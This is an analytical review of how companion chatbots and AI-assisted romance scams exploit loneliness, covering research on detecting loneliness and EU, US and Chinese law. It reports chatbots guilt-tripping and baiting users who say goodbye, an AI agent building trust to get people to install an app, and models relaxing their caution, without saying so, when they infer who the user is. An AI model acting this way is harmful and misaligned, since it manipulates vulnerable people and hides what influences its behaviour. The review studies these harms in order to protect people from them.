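Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, extra features and advertising, so their owners usually profit when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what these apps do when a user says goodbye. Many people close the app without a farewell, but in three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained one. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so the most engaged users are also the most likely to say goodbye.

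The researchers used a language model to play users on six apps. After four exchanges of small talk, the simulated user said goodbye, and two researchers judged whether the reply was emotionally manipulative. Some replies implied that the user was leaving too soon or hurting the chatbot. Others promised a secret or a selfie, or described the chatbot grabbing the user by the arm.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
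|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras at the time. Its result shows that a companion chatbot can let people leave politely, but one app isn't enough to show whether the business model made the difference. The audit also doesn't show whether the other companies wanted such replies or whether their models had learned them from fiction and role-play.

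An app can treat lonely users this way without detecting that they are lonely. The simulated users had had only four exchanges of casual conversation with the chatbot.

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a purpose-built companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The chatbot replied with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, all of which kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye. After the ordinary goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. After a reply that hinted at something unsaid ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"), they sent an average of 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The neediest reply, which began "I exist solely for you, remember?", had the smallest effect of the five, at 0.93 messages and 42 seconds.

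Curiosity appeared to explain the effect of the unfinished remark, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra messages. These explanations come from mediation analyses, so they have the same weakness as the mediation analysis in the Replika trial. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot.

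Part of the effect may come from ordinary politeness, since a question or an unfinished remark calls for an answer in a way that "Goodbye and take care" does not. A control reply that asked a neutral question would have helped to separate manipulation from politeness. An extra minute and a half is also a small harm in itself, and the tactic can backfire. In the paper's last experiment, manipulative replies made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it.

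The researchers tested whether the effect depends on how long people have been talking, but not whether it depends on loneliness. De Freitas later argued that a chatbot that appears distressed makes people want to care for it, and predicted that this would work better on users who are more attached to it. If so, lonely people who rely on a companion would find it especially hard to leave. However, the neediest reply had only a weak effect, and guilt did not account for any of the effect. Both findings count against this explanation, at least among people who had talked to the chatbot for 15 minutes. Users who have talked to the same companion for a year might respond differently.

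### Relief from loneliness

Companion chatbots can also make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and other colleagues found that a session with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-focused assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a week-long study with daily 15-minute conversations, the relief recurred but did not build up from one session to the next. The researchers expected feeling heard, the sense that someone has listened and understood, to matter more than how well the chatbot managed the conversation, and De Freitas reports that the results supported this.

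This is compatible with the lack of effect in the Replika trial. The UCLA scale mostly measures a person's typical level of loneliness, which may stay the same even if they feel better after every conversation.

Human company may reduce loneliness more than chatbots do. De Freitas cites a trial in which daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen peer. However, the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. He also cites a six-week study at a college in which students who used a wellness companion app became less lonely than students who got nothing. Students who expected the app to help may have reported less loneliness for that reason alone.

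A chatbot can both relieve loneliness and exploit it. If the relief wears off, a lonely person has a reason to come back the next day, and the company can use that to sell them something or make leaving unpleasant. An experiment that finds benefits is therefore not evidence that an app treats its lonely users fairly.

### Inside romance-baiting operations

Romance-baiting scams exploit people deliberately, whereas companion apps may do so without anyone having planned it. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) investigated how the criminal groups behind these scams use AI. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders, mostly from compounds in Southeast Asia, and 5 victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of whom had been trafficked. The other 30 included managers, money launderers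 and AI specialists.

The insiders described three stages. Workers first contact large numbers of people, often by pretending to have the wrong number. They then spend weeks or months building trust through daily messages. Once a victim trusts them, senior staff take over and push the fake investment. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages, which consist almost entirely of text conversation.

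Gressel and colleagues report that scam workers screen people for money and for susceptibility to manipulation. The paper lists loneliness as one sign of susceptibility, along with eagerness to connect, quick replies and a lack of scepticism. Workers drop people who seem poor or keep raising doubts. Surveys may therefore link loneliness to fraud partly because scammers spend more time on lonely people.

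All 34 scam insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None described an operation that had fully automated the trust-building stage. They said trafficked workers still cost less than AI. In the WIRED article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, Greenberg (2026) reports that the scam groups also collect ransoms for some of those workers, which gives them another reason not to replace the workers with AI.

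### An AI agent against human operators

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could build trust on its own. They enrolled 32 people from a university community and its wider network, and 22 finished. Participants believed the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days they texted two partners on WhatsApp, each for at least 15 minutes a day. One partner was a person and the other an AI agent, but participants thought both were human. Both partners followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks, without the romance.

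At the end, participants rated their trust in each partner. Greenberg reports average ratings of 3.78 out of 5 for the AI agent and 3.31 for the human. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007), with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8 points inferred from the p-value. The AI agent scored clearly higher on emotional trust and felt connection. Its lead on reliability was smaller and could be due to chance.

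On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% and the human partners 18%, or about 10 and 4 of the 22 participants. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no p-value. Every participant received both requests, so the p-value depends on how many people agreed to only one. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI agent's, an exact test gives p = 0.03. If one of those four refused the AI agent, it gives p = 0.07.

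The requests also differed. The AI agent asked people to try a productivity app that it claimed to have helped improve, while the human partners suggested a puzzle game. People may agree more readily to try a friend's work as a favour than to follow a recommendation. The researchers told Greenberg that two identical requests would have made participants suspicious. Swapping the apps for half of the participants would have separated the effect of the partner from the effect of the request.

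According to the paper, the human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, although Greenberg reports that the researchers described the human as an expert in romance scams. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and work under threat, so the comparison may underestimate them.

Participants sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI agent. One called the agent a good listener and wrote that "it made me feel heard and understood", the experience De Freitas credits with relieving loneliness. The agent may also have had an advantage in persistence, since it restarted lapsed conversations and did not get bored.

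When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly guessed which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It might also mean that people can spot an AI agent once they have a reason to look, in which case a timely warning could help.

The study did not measure how lonely participants were. One item in the connection questionnaire covered whether talking to the partner had helped them feel less lonely, but that is a judgement about the conversation and does not show which participants were lonely. The participants also did not anthropomorphise a machine in the usual sense, because they thought they were texting a person. An AI-run scam of this kind therefore needs only a lonely person who welcomes a new friend, and does not depend on lonely people seeing machines as more human.

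Installing a free app is also much easier than handing over savings, so the 46% is weak evidence of how many people would lose money. The agent ran on models from early 2025, and newer ones may be more persuasive or have better safeguards. Commercial content filters failed to detect simulated romance-baiting conversations, which look like ordinary friendly chat. Anthropic, whose Claude model wrote most of the agent's messages, told Greenberg that it has since added fraud detection and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers conversations that include the request for money, not the weeks of friendly chat before it.

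### Which studies compare lonely people with others

| Study | How loneliness enters | Result for lonely people |
|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Measured before use | Did not see Replika as more human |
| Fang and colleagues | Measured at the start and end | Main analyses only adjust for starting loneliness |
| Kim and colleagues | Compared across preferred styles | No significant difference between pairs of groups |
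| De Freitas and colleagues, on goodbyes | Not part of the main experiment | None |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Outcome of the experiments | Brief relief on average |
| Gressel and colleagues | One item about feeling less lonely after chats | None |

Only the Replika trial and the adolescent study directly compare lonelier people with others, and neither involves a harmful request. Guingrich and Graziano also looked for a vulnerable group. They used loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism, social health and mental health conditions to divide the 78 Replika users into 31 more vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable people. The more vulnerable group did not report a greater impact on their social lives (p = 0.40). But with groups this small, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.65 standard deviations. The grouping also combines loneliness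 with four other factors, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of loneliness.

The experiment on goodbyes would be the easiest to extend. Researchers could measure loneliness before the chat and test whether a needy reply prolongs the chat more for lonely people than for others, but they would need many more participants. In a comparison of 388 people, the needy reply increased the number of messages by 0.43 standard deviations. If half of those people had been lonely, the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the reply's effect between the two groups only if it was at least about 0.57 standard deviations, which is larger than the average effect. Detecting a difference of 0.2 with the same probability would take about 3,100 people.

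## Studies of inferring loneliness from text and behaviour

An AI system can detect a user's loneliness in three ways. The user may mention it, the system may infer it from the user's wording or habits, or the system's internal state may encode it even if its replies never mention it. Wording, speech and phone use are only weak signals of loneliness, so detectors that rely on them are wrong about many individuals. Research on internal states has focused on users' demographics and emotions rather than loneliness itself.

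### What users disclose

Many users say that they are lonely, and in those cases a system does not need a detector to infer it. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) analyses users' discussions of chatbots and finds that many turned to one when they felt lonely or isolated, often because the support they already had was not enough.

A chatbot could also estimate a user's loneliness score by working the three short UCLA questions into small talk. The questions avoid the word "lonely", so the user might not realise what was being measured. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot design, many participants found it unsettling when an assistant suddenly asked intimate questions. Users of companion chatbots may be less wary because they expect personal questions.

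Users' messages can also outlast the company that collected them. Character.ai filed for bankruptcy protection in mid-October 2026, and the law scholar Andelka Phillips warns in *The Ticker Tape* that its collection of sensitive conversations may pass to other companies. A new owner could search old messages for signs of loneliness, whatever the original company intended.

### Scoring loneliness in Reddit posts

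In *Why Are We Lonely?*, Kim, Paek and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5 could score loneliness in Reddit posts. They adapted 15 of the 20 statements in the UCLA Loneliness Scale so that a reader could judge them without questioning the author. For example, one became "The author is unhappy doing so many things alone". GPT-5 marked each statement "yes" (+1), "no" (−1) or "not judgeable" (0), so totals could range from −15 to 15.

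GPT-5 agreed with a student annotator on 76% of items in 29 posts by people caring for someone with a medical condition, and on 80% of items in 31 posts by other people. Agreement was lowest on items the student had marked "no", at 63% for caregivers and 47% for the others. GPT-5 was therefore weakest at recognising evidence that someone is not lonely, which a detector must do to avoid false alarms.

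The researchers had selected posts that already scored high for loneliness, so these figures do not measure how well GPT-5 tells lonely people from others. They also compare GPT-5 with one student's reading of the posts, not with a loneliness questionnaire filled in by the people who wrote them. An earlier step in the study was closer to a test of detection. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each of 202 posts discussed the writer's own loneliness. It found every post that the student had marked, but 42% of the posts it picked out were false alarms. The researchers had accepted false alarms at this step so that the model would miss as few posts as possible.

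Several of the forums were also about loneliness, so many people who posted there had in effect disclosed that they were lonely. Kim, Paek and colleagues advise against using their method to assess individuals.

### Speech and phone use

*Predictors of Loneliness in Older Adults Using Multimodal Analysis of Speech* (Khandode, Kosuri and colleagues, 2026) compared how 310 older adults spoke in telephone interviews with their scores on a loneliness questionnaire. Lonelier people referred less to other people (a correlation of −0.18), expressed more uncertainty (0.15) and had a slightly more negative tone (0.12). Predictions from a model that combined wording and sound correlated with loneliness at 0.298, compared with 0.283 for wording alone and 0.195 for sound alone. The combined model accounts for about 9% of the variation in loneliness. If the predicted and questionnaire scores are both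 normally distributed, the lonelier of two randomly chosen people would get the higher prediction 60% of the time.

The cues also differed by race. Standard word categories, such as negative emotion, were associated with high loneliness among white participants but not among Black participants. The combined model's correlation was 0.343 for white participants and 0.219 for Black participants. Khandode and colleagues suggest that standard word lists miss culturally specific ways of expressing distress. A detector that relied on these lists could overlook lonely people more often in some groups than in others.

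In *Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded how 88 university students used their phones, including screen time, typing and movement between places. They used a statistical model to estimate the students' scores on an eight-item UCLA loneliness scale. The estimates were off by an average of 3.29 points in the middle of the semester and 3.98 at the end. The paper describes these errors as "out of 32", but scores run from 8 to 32, so the errors are 14% and 17% of the scale's 24-point range.

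Whether such errors are small depends on how much the students' scores varied. If the standard deviation was 5 points (an illustrative figure), guessing the average for everyone would miss by about 4.0 points, and the phone data would add little. The model also selected 6 measures for mid-semester and 11 for the end from 1,064 candidates, such as the shortest time the phone was unlocked on day 4. With only 88 students, some of the selected measures probably matched the scores by chance. No measure appears on both lists for the same day.

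Wu and colleagues also gave the end-of-semester data to a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, one type of sensor at a time. Its average errors ranged from 7.4 to 11.1 points, and it overestimated loneliness with every sensor, by 6.7 to 10.9 points on average. When the researchers added the student's mid-semester data and score, the average errors fell to between 5.2 and 7.2 points, and the average overestimates to between 3.1 and 6.2. The statistical model had little overall bias.

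Using each student's earlier score as the prediction would probably have been more accurate than using the language model's estimate. If the two scores correlated at 0.73, as UCLA scores a year apart do, and had a standard deviation of 5, the average error would be about 2.9 points. If a chatbot can store a user's answer about how lonely they are, tracking their habits afterwards may therefore add little.

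### How a linear probe reads a user's attributes

A language model represents text as lists of numbers called activations, which change from one layer of the model to the next. Much of the research on inferring information about users from activations builds on *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024). They studied Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model with 5,120 activations per layer for each word or word fragment.

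A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates an attribute from these activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)))

Here the x values are the activations and the θ values are the probe's weights. Researchers leave the language model unchanged and choose the weights that best fit a set of conversations in which they already know the user's attribute. They then test the probe on other conversations.

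Chen and colleagues had two language models write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. To infer an attribute, they added an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and applied a probe (a classifier trained on a model's internal activations) to the activations at that sentence's last word. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute. With 19 real people, accuracy averaged 78% for age, gender and education after six turns of conversation.

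The researchers then altered the activations to see whether the answers changed. The chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. A user attribute can therefore affect a chatbot's answers even if the chatbot never mentions it.

The probes may only have picked up obvious clues in the text, so their accuracy cannot show whether the model forms a picture of its user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on only the words and letter sequences in the same artificial conversations, and it scored 92% to 98%. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by one model and tested it on the other's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so part of the original score reflected the writing model's style. The Hawaii result does not depend on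 the probes' accuracy. Whether the model forms a picture of its user may also matter little for a lonely user, because an operator can exploit obvious clues without looking inside the model.

### Users' emotional states

Later studies have tried to detect users' emotions. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used about 27,000 real chats and 31,000 adversarial prompts. They asked three open models multiple-choice questions about each user and treated the answers as the model's beliefs. One question was about the user's emotional state, but "lonely" was not among the options, which were neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad and excited.

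The researchers scored their probes from 0 to 1 across 13 attributes, where guessing would score about 0.34. Probes trained on explicit statements such as "I don't have much money" scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar statements, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the chats and prompts. Probes trained on the models' beliefs about those conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72. Part of the gap may arise because the explicit statements gave the user's attribute, while the test on chats and prompts used what the model inferred. Even so, a probe trained on explicit statements of loneliness might well miss users who only hint at it. The scores also measure how well a probe recovers the model's beliefs, not whether those beliefs are true.

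Loneliness is also hard to infer because it persists while a lonely person talks about other things, which is most of the time. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found separate internal representations for the emotions of the person speaking and those of the other person in a dialogue. These representations tracked the emotion relevant to the current passage and did not keep a lasting record of how someone felt.

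Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker had, even when it was unexpressed. In conversations on neutral topics, the probe was right 39% of the time, against 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data. The model can still refer back to earlier messages when needed. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that the emotion in a user's prompt stays detectable in a model's activations for hundreds of words or word fragments. That is roughly a page of text, whereas chronic loneliness lasts for months or years.

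Asking a model what it has inferred is not a reliable way to find out. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* that a decoder trained on activations revealed more about a model's beliefs than direct questions did. Inferences can also change how models behave. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *user awareness in frontier models* that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a particular AI researcher. According to Holmov and colleagues, the models rarely mention this awareness. However, a recognised researcher is very different from a lonely user, and these studies do not test whether models treat lonely people differently.

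### A detector applied to 1,000 users

Suppose that 15% of 1,000 users are lonely, and that a detector has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 170 | 290 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 680 | 710 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Only 41% of the flagged users are lonely. The detector classifies 800 of the 1,000 people correctly, an accuracy of 80%, but a detector that never flagged anyone would be right about 850. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of a detector's usefulness. The vulnerability scale that Leguizamon and colleagues tested against later fraud also gave mostly false warnings, for the same reason.

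Real detectors may do worse. If a company flagged the 290 users with the highest scores from a model as weak as the one for telephone interviews, about 70 of them would be lonely, compared with 44 if it picked users at random (assuming normally distributed scores). A larger share of flagged users would be lonely on a companion app, where loneliness may be more common. If half of the app's users were lonely, 80% of the people flagged by the original detector would be lonely, but the company could do nearly as well by treating every user as lonely.

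As with the fraud scale, false alarms hinder protection more than exploitation. If an app contacted the relatives of all 290 flagged users, it would intrude on 170 people who were not lonely and still miss 30 who were. An exploiter could still profit from the same flags. Suppose an app uses emotional pressure to sell a $10 extra, that 5% of lonely users and 1% of others buy it, and that each attempt costs the company 20 cents because it drives some users away. Trying it on everyone would bring in $160 and cost $200, a loss of $40. Trying it only on the flagged users would bring in $77 and cost $58, a profit of $19, even though most of them are not lonely.

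With the weaker detector, the company would roughly break even at these prices, so exploiting people profitably also requires some accuracy. If attempts cost nothing, the company would make the most money by pressuring everyone and would not need a detector. A weak signal is most valuable to an exploiter when pressuring the wrong people costs a modest amount.

How much evidence of loneliness a system needs depends on the action as well as the motive. A slightly warmer reply or a reminder about common scams does little harm to someone who is not lonely, so a well-meaning system can also take mild steps like these on a weak signal. Blocking a payment or alerting a family member requires much better evidence.

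### The cost of forbidding the inference

A rule against inferring loneliness would also prevent some of this help. Khandode and colleagues propose using speech analysis in wellness calls, alongside existing assessments, to alert care coordinators when an older person may be getting lonelier. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) includes a safety prompt instructing a chatbot to pay attention to the user's emotional state and "any signs of vulnerability", which requires some inference about the user.

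The signal could also help a chatbot notice romance-baiting scams, which commercial filters missed in simulations. If a user who has mentioned having nobody to talk to asks how to buy cryptocurrency on a new friend's advice, a chatbot that connects the two has more reason to ask about the friend. However, the friend's investment advice is a warning sign whether or not the user is lonely, and a chatbot could respond to it for every user. A ban would therefore do less harm here than in supportive conversation.

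*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) shows that outsiders can infer what a personalised system has stored about a user by observing its choices. Limiting how much the stored information affects those choices protects privacy but can also remove useful personalisation.

A ban would also be hard to enforce, because a model may infer that a user is lonely without saying so. Holmov and colleagues point out that suppressing the statement need not remove the inference's influence and may make that influence harder to inspect. A chatbot trained never to call a user lonely could still treat lonely users differently, with less evidence in the transcripts.

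Restricting what a system does with the inference is more practical. *You Are in Control of Your State* (2026) argues that a system that can identify when people are most open to changing their behaviour can serve their welfare or extract engagement from them, and calls for separating these uses. It also argues that users have a claim to know the evidence and objective behind a recommendation. A lonely user could then challenge a mistaken inference, or a correct one that the company is using to sell them something.

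## Legal texts and developers' rules on exploitation

Laws against exploiting the users of AI systems can protect people in listed groups, ban certain techniques of influence, or ban design features such as simulated affection. AI developers also write documents in which they ask their models to judge what serves a user. In Europe and the United States, the most detailed rules on companion chatbots protect only children. Lonely adults rely mainly on general bans on manipulation, which apply only when serious harm is at least likely, and on developers' own documents, which the companies can change.

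### What makes influence exploitative

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them, and that both sides can agree to an exploitative deal and gain from it. If a tow-truck driver charges a motorist stuck in a snowstorm ten times the normal price, the motorist is better off paying than staying in the snow, but the driver can charge that much only because the motorist has no alternative. Wertheimer suggested judging such a price against the price in a competitive market. A companion app could exploit lonely users in the same way if it relieved their loneliness but charged them far more than it could charge people with other company.

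*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) focuses on the method of influence rather than the terms of the deal. It defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weak points in how a person makes decisions. A notice that a subscription costs $20 a month is open influence. But if an app waits to show that notice until a user says he has nobody to talk to, and does not tell him why it appeared then, the influence is hidden even though the notice is true.

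Both accounts are hard to apply to a chatbot that begs a user to stay. The plea is open, and the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept people in the conversation partly by making them angry. The company's profit may be the only hidden part. Wertheimer's account can apply even when the victim knows what is happening, but it requires a standard of fairness, and a friend's attention has no market price to use as that standard.

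The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) define exploitation as using a vulnerability in a way that harms the exploited person or others. An overpriced but helpful companion app would meet that definition only if overpaying counts as harm.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans AI practices that involve harmful manipulation (Article 5(1)(a)) or exploit the vulnerabilities of certain groups (Article 5(1)(b)). Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks either one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission has published guidelines on how it interprets the bans, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the bans authoritatively.

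| Condition | Article 5(1)(a): manipulation | Article 5(1)(b): vulnerable groups |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | The same |
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Behaviour | Materially distorts it by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorts it |
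| Harm | Causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | The same |

A practice must meet all four conditions, and there must be a plausible causal link between what the system does, the change in behaviour and the harm.

A technique can count as purposefully manipulative even if nobody at the company intended it. According to the European Commission, a system might learn to manipulate from its training data, or from human feedback that rewards manipulative replies. The ban does not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the company has taken appropriate precautions. It also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, so it is broader than Susser and colleagues' definition.

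Regulators do not have to prove that the system has changed anyone's behaviour, only that it is likely to. They normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but they can consider a particular individual when the manipulation is personalised. This could matter for a lonely user, because an appeal that a chatbot tailors to one person's grief might not sway the average user.

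The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and leaves people free to decide. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, but the Commission considers a system manipulative if it secretly infers consumers' emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. A company that timed sales offers to follow confessions of loneliness would be doing something very similar.

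Significant harm is probably the hardest condition to meet. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe, widespread, lasting and reversible it is, and how vulnerable the affected people are. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users dependent on it, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. Most harm to lonely users would be much less severe, such as a subscription they regret or less time spent with friends.

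BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) that Article 5 is of limited use against companion apps, criticising its uncertain definitions and a harm test that often excludes psychological harm. The guidelines explicitly include psychological harm but state that it accumulates over time and is difficult to measure. The month-long ChatGPT trial, for example, could not establish whether heavier use made people more dependent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the conditions set a high threshold and include some highly subjective elements.

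### Loneliness in the Commission's guidelines

Paragraph 109 of the guidelines excludes loneliness from the "specific social or economic situation" in Article 5(1)(b) because anyone may experience loneliness. The European Commission reads that phrase as a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group, such as people in extreme poverty or a religious minority. According to the same paragraph, Article 5(1)(a) may still cover the exploitation of lonely people.

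This reasoning is open to challenge because temporary unemployment and excessive debt can qualify under the guidelines, and anyone may experience those too. A better reason is that a regulator can verify economic circumstances such as unemployment and debt, whereas loneliness is a feeling.

A lonely 71-year-old may have legal protection because of age that a lonely 40-year-old does not. In the older person's case, a regulator may not need to show that the system used a manipulative technique or impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The guidelines also treat some risks as unacceptable for older people but acceptable for other adults.

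The vulnerability must be due to age, so being old is not enough. The guidelines connect older people's vulnerability with reduced cognitive capacity and difficulty with modern technology. They mention isolation as something scammers may exploit to make manipulation more effective, but not as a vulnerability in itself. A mentally sharp older widower whose only weakness is grief might therefore get no more protection than a younger man. A lonely 40-year-old with long-term depression, however, might qualify for protection because of disability, which includes long-term mental impairments.

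The high rates of exploitation among younger adults in Yang and colleagues' survey suggest that age is also an imperfect guide to who needs protection. Listing protected groups makes a law more predictable, but the list reflects its drafters' assumptions about who is vulnerable.

Later changes have left this position intact. The European Commission published the guidelines in February 2025, and the final version is dated 29 July 2025. In July 2026 the European Union amended Article 5 to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, but it did not change the bans on manipulation and exploitation. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

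Other EU laws fill part of the gap. Data protection law requires companies to process personal data fairly, and the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. But in May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, found that the EU had no legal framework specifically for companion chatbots.

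### The proposed EU KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed such rules, but only for children, on 17 September 2026. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* aims to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems. It would set a minimum age of 15 for opening accounts on certain social media without an adult, but for chatbots it focuses on design. It was still a proposal in November, when *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) described a survey of French children. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it.

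Article 14 would apply to AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they also could not use what a minor had said in earlier conversations, except where necessary for safety. They would have to assess the risks before release, and all but the smallest companies would have to keep monitoring them afterwards.

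Roeingh points out that dependence may develop through many messages that each seem harmless. A companion chatbot might bring up that a child was lonely yesterday, say that it missed them and promise always to be there. Companions are also useful because they can comfort lonely teenagers, so the law has to distinguish harmful dependence from ordinary attachment. He adds that Article 14 does not address training, even though training can produce the warm, agreeable behaviour that makes a chatbot feel like a friend.

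Providers would find it hard to predict from present evidence which features are likely to create dependence. Neither the voices nor the topics assigned in the ChatGPT trial significantly affected dependence, and the trial followed only adults and lasted four weeks.

### American state laws on companion chatbots

Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

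All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI system and to direct those who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Neither requirement does much to prevent exploitation, since emotional pressure can work on users who know that a chatbot is a program.

Ten of the laws, all except New York's and Rhode Island's, add protections for minors. Tobey and colleagues say these protections generally include reasonable measures against manipulative engagement and emotional dependence. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), California's law lacks the stronger bans on manipulative engagement found in Washington and Oregon.

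The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225*, the bill behind the state's law, targets techniques that make a chatbot start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives two examples in *A view from DC*. A chatbot may not build a romantic bond with a minor, or ask for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". The second example is close to Wertheimer's idea of unfair advantage. A regulator could look for such requests in a transcript without measuring anyone's loneliness or harm.

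Washington's law on AI companion chatbots gives adults much less protection than minors. The law firm Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* explains that a chatbot must identify itself as artificial at the start, then remind adults every three hours and minors every hour. People can sue companies under the law, but it excludes general virtual assistants, so it may not cover a lonely person who confides in one instead of a companion app.

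New York went further for minors on 28 October 2026, when its governor signed a law restricting twelve categories of chatbot features. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the restricted features include simulated human emotions, flattery and engagement tactics that override safety measures. The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that act sad when young users leave, which makes the users feel guilty and stay longer. The law also restricts using personal information that a child disclosed more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.

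Such specific bans can prohibit helpful behaviour too. Brinsa cites two examples from the Future of Privacy Forum. "I'm proud of you for telling me that" could be encouragement or illegal flattery. If a child mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a peanut candy bar the next, the chatbot might not warn them, because it may not be allowed to use the earlier message. California's new law, SB 1119, instead requires companies to take reasonable measures against harmful behaviour, along with risk assessments and independent audits. This allows more useful replies, but it also makes it easier to argue that a harmful reply was an isolated failure.

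In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) doubts that more state laws will help. She counts nearly 100 state bills and warns of conflicting requirements that fail to protect children. She prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

### China's rules on human-like AI services

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, sought comment on draft rules for human-like AI services. The draft covers services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users, including adults. It bans using emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions and forbids providers to make addiction or replacing human contact a design goal. Providers must also let users leave easily and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

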